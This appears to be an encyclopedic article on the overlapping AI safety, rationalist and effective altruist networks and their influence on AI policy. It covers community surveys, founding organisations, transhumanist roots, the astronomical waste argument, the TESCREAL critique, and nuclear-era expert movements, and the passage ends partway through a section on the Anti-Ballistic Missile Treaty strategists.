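# How AI safety, rationalist and effective altruist networks connect to AI policy

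## The communities, their main organisations and the ties between them

Three overlapping communities have supplied many of the people, much of the money and several of the ideas behind attempts to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They are AI safety researchers, the rationalist community that formed around two blogs, and the effective altruism movement, which began with charitable giving. They started at different times and for different reasons, but by the early 2020s they shared funders, employers and conferences, and a fair number of people were active in all three.

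AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. The field's boundaries are disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) favour a simpler, broader account, under which a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause. A study of racial bias in hiring software would then qualify. They observe, however, that people in the field tend to use the term more narrowly, to mean preventing catastrophe from future systems. The narrow usage prevails in policy debate, where it separates AI safety from AI ethics, which covers research and advocacy on bias, accountability, labour and other harms of AI systems already in use.

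The rationalist community formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias, from 2006, and LessWrong, from 2009, among people who wanted to improve their own reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, produced much of what they read. He had already spent years arguing that a machine more intelligent than humans could destroy humanity, and many readers began to share his worry. Others came for the probability theory or through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan novel, which 28.5% of respondents to a 2023 census of LessWrong readers named as their route to the site.

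Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill asked people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. EA organisations typically rank causes by how large the problem is, how far extra effort would reduce it, and how little others already do about it (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025, *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*). Deworming pills and bed nets against malaria scored well and became early favourites.

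The same method, combined with two further ideas, led some effective altruists to AI. The first is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second is longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. If a catastrophe would prevent a trillion future people from ever living, cutting its probability by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation, which few charities can match. But nobody can measure the number of future people or the change in probability. One of the effective altruists whom Taillandier and colleagues interviewed, a donor to malaria charities, called such expected values "kind of like magic numbers". People who expect the danger within a few decades can also worry about AI for the sake of people now alive, without accepting longtermism.

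### Where the communities overlap

Effective altruists prioritise other causes alongside AI. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan summarises the answers of roughly 1,850 people to the movement's 2024 survey. About 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about 70% gave global health and poverty a similarly high rating. Asked how the movement should divide its resources, respondents gave on average 35.0% to longtermist causes, 36.6% to near-term causes that help humans and 24.3% to near-term causes that help animals.

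Highly engaged respondents, however, differed from the average, giving 38.9% to longtermist causes and only 29.6% to near-term human ones. Engagement predicted people's priorities far better than demographics did. Staff at the movement's organisations are presumably among its most engaged members, so those organisations may lean further towards AI than the membership does. Longtermism itself is less popular than its prominence suggests. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a separate sample of effective altruists as lukewarm about it, based mainly on two agree-or-disagree statements, though readers questioned that interpretation.

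Rationalists and effective altruists overlap only partly. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 28.2% of those who answered considered themselves members of effective altruism, 34.7% chose "sorta", and 37.1% said no.

Many people in AI safety do not call themselves effective altruists either. The most prominent are Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who lead the AI company Anthropic as chief executive and president. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, cites reporting by Time magazine that found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, but adds that neither sibling has identified as an effective altruist. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, as half a dozen national institutes and agencies entered a field that had relied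 almost entirely on one donor. Researchers at these institutes may have no connection with effective altruism or rationalism.

### The main organisations

Some of the founders came from transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to change and exceed their biological limits. Others came from moral philosophy or finance. These are the organisations named most often, listed by year of founding.

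- 2000: Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded; since 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- 2005: Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's centre at Oxford for the study of existential risk; the university closed it in 2024.
- 2007: GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld set up after working at a hedge fund.
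- 2009: LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum and a place where AI safety researchers publish.
- 2009: Giving What We Can, Ord and MacAskill's pledge campaign.
- 2011: 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser named after the length of a working life.
- 2014: Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and spends mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former journalist Cari Tuna; Coefficient Giving since 2025.
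- 2014: Future of Life Institute, which campaigns and makes grants against extreme risks from technology.
- 2018: GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the Future of Humanity Institute and became independent in 2021.
- 2022: Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit for research and advocacy, best known for a one-sentence statement of 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI.

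GiveWell and Giving What We Can had nothing to do with AI when they began. Many EA organisations later moved from global poverty towards AI risk. Some critics see this shift as a lapse from evidence into speculation, while Taillandier and colleagues see in it an unresolved disagreement about what philanthropy is for.

Effective altruism's best-known donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt in 2022 and was later convicted of fraud. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that fewer people engaged with the centre's programmes in 2023 and 2024, and that the number then grew by 20–25% in 2025.

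### Age, sex, education, race and politics

Effective altruists and rationalists both survey their own communities. The 2024 EA Survey, run by the research group Rethink Priorities, had 2,078 respondents, and the 2023 LessWrong census had 558. Not all respondents answered every question.

| | EA Survey, 2024 | LessWrong census, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | mean 32.4, median 31 | mean 30.5, median 29 |
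| Gender | 68.8% men, 26.3% women | about 76% men, 15.5% women |
| Race | 75% white | 78.9% white (non-Hispanic) |
| Education | of those naming a university, almost 30% attended one of the world's top 25 | about 70% hold a bachelor's degree or higher |
| Politics | 70% left or centre-left, 11.9% centre, 7.3% libertarian, 4.5% right | 32.3% liberal, 25.2% libertarian, 22.3% social democrat, 2.0% conservative |

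The two groups look much alike except in politics, where libertarians make up a quarter of the LessWrong sample and a small fraction of the EA one. That comparison is rough because LessWrong respondents chose from a list of ideological labels, while the EA Survey used a left-to-right scale with libertarian as a separate choice. Effective altruists have been getting older since 2014, when the median age of respondents was 25. Recent joiners include more women and fewer white respondents than the early cohorts.

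Nobody knows how well the samples represent the movements, because there is no membership roll to check them against. The EA Survey's analysts suspect that less engaged people are less likely to reply. The number who answered its question on gender fell from 3,245 in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024, and a shrinking sample can change a percentage even if nobody's answer changes. Three-quarters of the LessWrong respondents found the census through the site, which favours regular readers. Neither survey specifically sampled AI safety researchers, though 15.6% of the LessWrong respondents worked or studied in AI.

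Among highly engaged effective altruists, 12.8% gave government and policy as their main career strategy, compared with 7.2% of less engaged ones.

### Epistemic communities and epistemic cultures

Political scientists used the term "epistemic community" for expert networks that shape policy well before anyone applied it to AI. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim to which they apply their competence.

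In Haas's account, such a network starts to gain influence when officials face a technical problem they do not understand. They cannot work out where their interests lie, so they turn to specialists, who interpret the problem and in doing so suggest which policies make sense. If the specialists then take posts in ministries and international bodies, their way of seeing the problem becomes part of those institutions.

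*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) contrasts epistemic communities with corporations, which act from self-interest, with lobbying groups, which have a fixed agenda, and with advocacy networks, whose members share ideals. An epistemic community's policy goals must follow from its expert knowledge. Once officials suspect another motive, the experts lose their authority. This helps explain why the Trump administration officials who attacked effective altruism in September 2026 called it an ideology.

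Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI safety qualifies as an epistemic community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their study as an ethnography of the field's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, which traced the community's influence to close-knit networks and shared jargon, among other things. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) had already applied Haas's concept to a much larger group: AI researchers, engineers, students and campaigners of every kind, including those who opposed autonomous weapons or worked on bias. Belfield, then at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, could largely assume that the group's expertise was recognised, because governments already accepted AI researchers as experts on AI.

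AI safety taken alone was weakest on recognition, at least in its early years. An effective altruist told Taillandier and colleagues that the main advocates for the movement's causes had no academic or professional background in them, and gave Yudkowsky, who left school early, as one example. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. Consistent with this, respondents to the 2024 EA Survey who favoured deferring to mainstream experts were less inclined to prioritise AI risks. However, an abstract of the work by Ahmed and colleagues, on the website of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, places members of the community throughout the technology industry, academia and policy organisations. Many of them now hold the kind of position that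 officials recognise. The label therefore fits the field of the 2020s better than the small circle of 2005.

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina defined epistemic cultures as "cultures that create and warrant knowledge". She developed the idea from fieldwork in two laboratories, one in molecular biology and one in high-energy physics. Kruse and Silvast explain in *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures* that she was interested in the instruments, methods and habits by which a field decides that it knows something. Different instruments, methods and habits would have produced different knowledge. Applying the idea to AI safety means studying forum posts, probability forecasts and prize contests as well as journal articles.

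Cross hypothesises that more cohesive epistemic communities have more influence on policy. But members who read the same forums and rely on one another's reputations can also share the same mistakes, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* lists monoculture among the risks that Ahmed and colleagues identified.

### Kinds of tie

A tie is any recorded link between two people or organisations, and some ties are much stronger than others. A job is a strong tie because an employer directs an employee's work, but it is weak evidence of motive. Nolan and Forlini report that many effective altruists have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where they work with colleagues who joined for the research or the salary. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, as Scribner notes, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in connection with the grant.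 The board seat gave Karnofsky a vote on how OpenAI was run, which money alone does not give a funder.

A joint paper is evidence only that its authors agreed on that paper. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, had authors from the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group with quite different priorities.

Friendships are clearly common in these communities, though they are harder to trace because people seldom record them. Effective altruists share houses and meet at conferences, and about one in six respondents to the LessWrong census had been in a romantic relationship with someone they met through the community.

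A shared idea is the weakest of these ties. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines brought the catastrophe of machine dominance nearer, but he died in 1964 and belonged to none of the movements described here. By Belfield's count, more than 8,000 people signed an open letter for safe and beneficial AI after a conference in Puerto Rico in 2015. Their signatures show that they agreed with the letter, but establishing that a signatory was an effective altruist would take better evidence, such as the person's own statement.

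Grants are the ties most easily misread. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended more than $170 million in grants to organisations working on risks from advanced AI, biosecurity and pandemics, criminal justice reform and animal welfare, according to Taillandier and colleagues. A group campaigning for shorter prison sentences could receive a grant without holding any view about AI, yet a funding diagram would still connect it to the same funder as an AI safety laboratory.

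## The descent from transhumanism and the dispute over what it shows

The connection to transhumanism rests on shared people as well as shared ideas, which alone would be weak evidence. Several people who made human extinction from AI a cause in the 2000s had met in the 1990s on a transhumanist mailing list, where most members distrusted government. Some critics of effective altruism see a hidden agenda in this history, and others trace it further back, to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century.

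Transhumanism is older than the mailing list. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier 2024) begins its history in Britain after the First World War, with the geneticist J.B.S. Haldane and the crystallographer J.D. Bernal. Both were socialists who thought that remaking the human body would require abolishing capitalism. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. Over the following decades, the movement's centre moved to the United States and its politics shifted from socialism to liberalism, including an extreme free-market kind.

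### From the Extropians to longtermism

In 1988 Max More and Tom W. Bell, two graduate students at the University of Southern California, started a magazine called Extropy. They used the word to mean the opposite of entropy, and it stood for longer lives, greater intelligence and expansion into space. According to Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002), their mailing list opened in 1991 and drew thousands of subscribers, most of whom never met another Extropian in person. More's published principles included "spontaneous order", a preference for markets and voluntary arrangements over the state. Most Extropians wanted private contracts to replace all government, including policing and defence, and Bell proposed a settlement in international waters. In a poll of the list in early 2002, 56% of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists. Subscribers occasionally discussed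 how new technologies might cause a catastrophe, but Hughes found that they generally dismissed the dangers as easy to fix or worth accepting.

Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, belonged to this circle. In 1998 (1997 by Hughes's account) he and others founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make room for other political views and partly to win academic respectability. Max More contributed to its founding declaration, but Bostrom, the British utilitarian David Pearce and Anders Sandberg, who had started a Swedish transhumanist group, had more influence on the text. They wrote that it would be tragic if technophobia and needless prohibitions kept people from the benefits of technology, and also if a disaster or war involving advanced technologies drove intelligent life extinct. In an accompanying list of questions and answers, they made transhumanists responsible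 for foreseeing such disasters and shaping public policy to prevent them. Bostrom (2003) revised the list after moving to Oxford's philosophy faculty.

James Hughes, a sociologist on the association's executive committee, wanted a sharper break with the Extropians. In the version of *The Politics of Transhumanism* posted to a transhumanist mailing list, he urged transhumanists to use government to address worries about the equity, safety and efficacy of the new technologies. He wrote that this would help them attract "a larger, broader audience".

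Eliezer Yudkowsky also debated on the Extropians' list. He co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about the "singularity", by which he meant the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and whatever followed from it. At first he wanted it to happen as soon as possible. Torres (2025) writes in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* that in the early 2000s Yudkowsky expected his own team to build a superintelligence around 2008. Yudkowsky later said he had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be moral. Once he gave up that assumption, he turned to designing "Friendly AI", and eventually to warning that nobody knew how to build a superintelligence safely.

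Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005, and Sandberg joined him there. The institute studied the ethics of human enhancement alongside existential risk. In its early days it sponsored the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky wrote alongside the economist Robin Hanson, who had also been on the Extropians' list.

Bell and Taillandier find reasons beyond public relations for Bostrom's turn to government in his writing on existential risk from 2002 onwards. People usually learn to handle a dangerous technology by trial and error, which is impossible if a single error kills everyone. Markets do not help much either, because a company can seldom earn money now by slightly raising the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Bostrom concluded that states would have to cooperate, and that preventing the destruction of humankind could justify overriding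 national sovereignty. This conclusion could appal even Extropians who accepted his hopes for the future.

Toby Ord was the main link between transhumanism and effective altruism. He wrote a 2006 paper with Bostrom on bias against human enhancement, three years before he and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can. He later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk. MacAskill had no comparable transhumanist past. When he and other philosophers began to use the word "longtermism", around 2017, they defined it by the moral importance of future people and did not mention enhancing them. A longtermist can therefore both expect and want future people to remain ordinary humans.

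The descent from transhumanism is well documented for a handful of founders, but there is much less evidence of it for the thousands of people who joined effective altruism after 2009, many of them to give money to malaria charities.

### The astronomical waste argument

Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" connected the transhumanist future with charity by calculating how many lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. The Virgo supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom estimated that machines powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated minds at a time. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that a computer could hold a mind, he also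 gave a figure based on 10¹⁰ biological humans around each star, which is about 10¹⁴ lives lost per second.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology quickly, even though these numbers seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a minute fraction of the future, while extinction wastes all of it. If the settled universe stayed habitable for a billion years, arriving ten million years late would lose 1% of its value, which is as bad as adding one percentage point to the risk of never arriving. *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023) quotes at length the passage in which Bostrom made reducing existential risk a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* notes that people who now use the phrase typically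 mean the cost of extinction, although Bostrom coined it for the cost of delay.

The argument does not need space travel. In 2013 Bostrom repeated it for an Earth that stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century:

- Future lives: 10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶.
- One millionth of one percentage point: 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸.
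- Expected lives saved by cutting extinction risk that much: 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million.

A charity that saves a life for $5,000, roughly what the best malaria programmes achieve, would need $500 billion to match this.

The arithmetic is correct, so a critic has to reject one of the premises. The most obvious one to reject is that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to a death. Many philosophers deny this and count only people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. The narrowest version of this view counts only the eight billion people now alive, which makes the same reduction in risk worth 80 lives rather than 100 million. Bostrom discussed such views in the 2003 paper and noted that people who hold them have some reason to want speed as well as safety, since life-extending technology might arrive in time to benefit them.

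Another premise is that humanity, having survived this danger, will survive later ones. If the risk of extinction is 1% in every century, humanity can expect to last about a hundred more centuries, so the number of future lives falls from 10¹⁶ to 10¹¹ and the gain falls to 1,000 lives. Bostrom's conclusion therefore requires an unusually dangerous period followed by a very long safe one, which is what Ord and others believe we face.

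A critic may also refuse to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous values at all. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, reports that philosophers sympathetic to longtermism mostly treat the extreme results as paradoxes and look for ways to block them. Effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they stop following an argument when it leads somewhere monstrous, though few can say why they stop at one point rather than another. Finally, somebody has to know that a given grant or law reduces the risk. A research programme intended to make AI safer might speed up AI development instead, and then the same enormous number would count against the programme.

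Few people in AI safety base their case on a probability of one in a hundred million. Those who expect dangerous AI within decades can justify regulation without appealing to the 10¹⁶ future lives, and if they are wrong about the danger, citing those lives is a poor substitute for evidence of it.

### What the historians add

Histories of transhumanism show a movement whose members agreed about technology but very little else. Sandberg wrote in 1994 that each group attached transhumanism to the politics it already had.

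Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, studied mainly American sources from the 1960s onwards on cryonics (freezing the dead for later revival), nanotechnology and superintelligence. She distinguishes three conceptions of the posthuman future, each with its own idea of what drives history:

| Conception | What brings the future about |
|---|---|
| Promethean | individuals who use technology to free themselves from every limit |
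| Spontaneous | markets, which put scattered knowledge in order |
| Scalar | rational adding-up of individual interests over the long term |

Taillandier sees all three as liberal ideas and as part of the postwar effort to give liberalism a new future. But they partly conflict. More's Extropians relied on the individual and the market. The astronomical waste argument clearly depends on adding up interests, which may require overriding individuals and markets.

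Another essay by Taillandier, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, sets out libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of the posthuman. She examines themes of revolutionary change, gradual improvement through the ethical use of enhancement technologies, and reducing existential risk so that intelligence and civilisation survive. The label "conservative" suits people who expect superintelligent machines but whose main concern is that nothing irreplaceable gets lost. That concern helps explain why their proposals look so much like ordinary safety regulation, with its inspections and licences.

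Bell and Taillandier compare the political orders that transhumanists wanted. The socialists of the 1920s hoped to do away with competing nation states, and the Extropians hoped to escape from all states. Bostrom kept both states and capitalism but wanted strong global coordination above them. He also described a "singleton", a single decision-making entity at the highest level, which a future AI might become. Bell and Taillandier argue that these visions share a belief that changing human nature matters more than reforming institutions, a greater concern for humanity than for any nation, and "vanguardism", which gives a special role to a scientific or economic elite.

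Of the ideas inherited from transhumanism, vanguardism bears most directly on AI policy. A small group that believes it understands a danger better than the public does will be tempted to settle the matter among experts. Some people inside the field have made this complaint. *Democratising Risk*, a 2021 critique of existential-risk studies, was written by two researchers who agreed with parts of longtermism and transhumanism. They found that colleagues demanded far more proof of their case for democracy than of ideas closer to the field's orthodoxy. Their example was differential technological development, Bostrom's proposal to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which the field had adopted wholesale with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it.

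### The "Trojan horse" claim

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student in development policy at the University of Antwerp, went much further in a 2023 working paper, calling effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In Gleiberman's account, transhumanists found around 2000 that their libertarian image was a liability. They first presented their technologies as humanitarian projects that would save lives, then found it more effective to stress their dangers. Gleiberman calls this inoculation, because admitting a project's faults in advance protects it from attack. Gleiberman argues that effective altruism completed the change of image by introducing newcomers to causes such as bed nets, while people who became more deeply involved were told that the far future mattered more.

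Some of the evidence for a descent from transhumanism is striking. In 2002 the Singularity Institute was already appealing to donors in the language of effective giving, asking "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" It presented superhuman AI as a remedy for cancer, AIDS, hunger and poverty. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to end ageing, argued in 2006 that such research would add more years of healthy life than feeding the starving. Gleiberman also finds the Extropians' goals strikingly similar to the projects that Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation, the FTX Future Fund, invited people to propose in 2022. Prominent figures in AI safety do want advanced AI to be built eventually. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2018 that never building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level abilities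 in every area, would be a tragedy on the scale of extinction.

But the Trojan horse claim requires that people knowingly hid their aims, and the case for that is weak. Gleiberman treats Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism* as an important strategy document, but Hughes originally wrote it for an academic conference, according to the title page of the 2001 version, and leading transhumanists did not rally behind it. Sandberg (2002) called it important without agreeing with its conclusions. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, attacked its treatment of the singularity and found its sorting of everyone by their attitude to liberalism "appallingly parochial". He also pointed out that he had taken "the most worried outlook" in an earlier debate about runaway nanomachines on the Extropians' list, so his fear of catastrophe predated Hughes's advice to talk about safety.

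The people who built effective altruism's global poverty wing also didn't act as if they were helping to conceal a focus on AI. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong and advised against donating to it. He later changed his mind about AI risk, and did so publicly. Money did eventually move towards AI, as Gleiberman observes, but the record would look much the same whether people had changed their minds over several years or concealed their aims, and the working paper has little evidence to distinguish the two. The movement's members still rate global health about as highly as AI.

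Gleiberman also wrote that effective altruists consider it wrong-headed to halt the development of superintelligence. That was a fair description of much of the movement, but it fits Yudkowsky badly. In 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium, and in 2025 he and Soares published a book arguing for an international ban. Torres, reviewing the book, accused them of hiding a "radical transhumanist agenda" behind their concern for safety. Both men do hope for a posthuman future after the ban, but they have said so openly for years. A legislator judging whether a moratorium is wise can leave that hope aside, since the moratorium would stop the same machines whatever its sponsors' long-term hopes.

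### TESCREAL and the claim of eugenic roots

The broadest version of the genealogical criticism comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. According to Jacobin (2025), they coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians believe that superhuman intelligence is coming and that people should steer its arrival. Modern cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe.

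Gebru and Torres published their full argument in the journal First Monday in 2024. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they say that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI are rooted in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) reports that they based this on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on money and projects, and histories of eugenics. Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton and tried to control who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter human traits within a generation. They argue that transhumanism belongs to the second wave and descends from the first, and that the other six ideologies are closely tied to transhumanism.

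They give four reasons for treating the seven as one bundle: shared origins and overlapping membership, belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and support from very rich people, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Dustin Moskovitz and Marc Andreessen.

Transhumanism does have roots in eugenics. Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society, and Haldane advocated selective breeding. More recent evidence includes a 1996 email from Bostrom to the Extropians' list, which used a racial slur and asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He apologised for it in January 2023. His 2002 paper on existential risks briefly discussed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, although he thought other developments would overtake them. Gebru and Torres also point to a preoccupation with IQ and to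 support for Charles Murray, whose writing on race and intelligence they regard as scientific racism.

According to Bell and Taillandier, however, Haldane thought that mainstream eugenicists used obsolete biology to justify racial and economic inequality. Bostrom rejected compulsory planning and wanted parents to make their own genetic choices, with state subsidies for beneficial ones and a ban on harmful ones. Hughes writes that in 2000 he revealed that a neo-Nazi website had joined a ring of linked transhumanist sites. He says most participants abhorred the site's Nazism but could not agree to expel it, and the ring's owner dissolved the ring instead. In February 2002 the World Transhumanist Association voted to denounce all doctrines of racial supremacy. Gebru and Torres doubt such disavowals. Part of the disagreement is over what "eugenics" means. Some people use the word for any attempt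 to improve heredity, including embryo screening for disease, while others use it only for coercion and racial hierarchy.

This history has little direct bearing on AI policy. A law that requires a company to test its model for dangerous capabilities does not depend on any assumption about heredity. Gebru and Torres make a separate argument that does bear on regulation. They say engineers cannot properly test a system for safety when its uses are undefined, so they should build systems with specific purposes instead. The abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reprints opens with this point. Their argument does not depend on Huxley's interest in eugenics, and neither does their complaint that talk of distant risks draws attention away from present harms.

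Several writers have objected that common ancestry does not refute a view. Yudkowsky made an early version of this objection in 2002, when Hughes likened the singularity to the Second Coming. He replied that people had once believed in winged angels and the Wright brothers flew anyway, and that anyone who thinks the singularity impossible has to address the technical arguments for it. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* objects to the grouping itself, arguing that a critic can discredit any idea by grouping it with several bad ones. These replies are effective against attempts to show that AI is harmless by pointing to who first worried about it. They are less effective against Gebru and Torres's historical question of why so many people want to build AGI, because ancestry is relevant to answering it.

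Brennan concedes that the people grouped under the TESCREAL acronym have something in common. Yudkowsky would stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen, a venture capitalist, thinks that delay causes deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to assume that everybody who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all. An effective altruist may well fear advanced AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Torres has since denied making that assumption and excludes, for example, effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare. Hughes, who had earlier criticized the Extropians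 from the left, also disputed the TESCREAL thesis, co-writing a reply in 2023 that described it as a conspiracy theory.

Hardly anyone uses the TESCREAL label for themselves. Andreessen did for a time, putting "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, as Torres noted in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres argues that effective altruists and accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have nearly identical visions of the future. Even if they do, the two camps want opposite laws. The category may help describe how Silicon Valley imagines the future, but it is a poor guide to who will support which bill because it includes both the leading advocates of a ban and some of the leading opponents of regulation.

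The fear of losing control to machines also has sources outside transhumanism. Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning came from his work on automatic control. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human abilities and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. I.J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines. It would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good at length in the 1993 essay that popularized the singularity, and the Extropians took the idea from Vinge.

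## Earlier expert movements that sought to steer technology policy

Wiener, Turing and Good warned about thinking machines but did not campaign for laws about them. Other scientists of their time campaigned over nuclear weapons and later genetic engineering, and people in AI safety often look to them for lessons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to the governance of AI. In these campaigns, physicists failed to put the atomic bomb under international control, arms-control experts helped bring about a treaty that lasted thirty years, and biologists got safety rules largely of their own design.

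### The atomic scientists and Pugwash

The physicist Leo Szilard worried about an atomic bomb before anyone knew how to build one. In 1939 he urged colleagues to keep their results on nuclear fission secret, and helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. In a 2015 study that Hatz cites, Katja Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts had at best limited or ambiguous success. The warning to Roosevelt also helped start the American bomb programme.

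Niels Bohr, a leading nuclear physicist, urged Roosevelt and Churchill in person in 1944 to put atomic weapons under international control, but persuaded neither. After Hiroshima, atomic scientists had a much larger audience. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, formed a federation, started the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and lobbied Congress for civilian control of atomic energy. In 1946 Congress gave control to a civilian commission instead of the military.

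International control was the larger aim. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, much of it the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed giving an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Bernard Baruch took a revised plan to the United Nations that June, and the Soviet Union rejected it. According to one of the studies in Hatz's review, Soviet leaders thought the plan would make American dominance permanent. In another, Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and manoeuvring in Washington. They still find some encouragement in the episode, because between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

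In 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, became the main organiser of the conferences that followed. Participants spoke privately and as individuals, but many also advised their governments, so they could pass on persuasive arguments to Moscow or Washington within weeks. The conferences did not bring about disarmament, and their contribution to the partial test ban of 1963 is hard to establish because participants were giving the same advice through other channels.

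### The strategists behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

A second group of experts wanted to make the nuclear standoff less dangerous, and most of them gave up on a quick end to it. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler (1992) describes them as an epistemic community with several factions. Some were economists and mathematicians from RAND, a research institute that began as an Air Force project and now also works on AI policy. Others were physicists who had worked in the wartime laboratories.

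Their main idea was that defending cities against missiles could make war more likely. If each side can still destroy the other after a surprise attack, neither gains by attacking first. A missile defence weakens this balance because it works best against an enemy that has already lost most of its missiles. In a crisis, the defended side might therefore be tempted to strike first, and its opponent, expecting this, might strike sooner. In peacetime, the opponent would build more missiles. Adler quotes a historian who says most senior American officers found such theories "odd".

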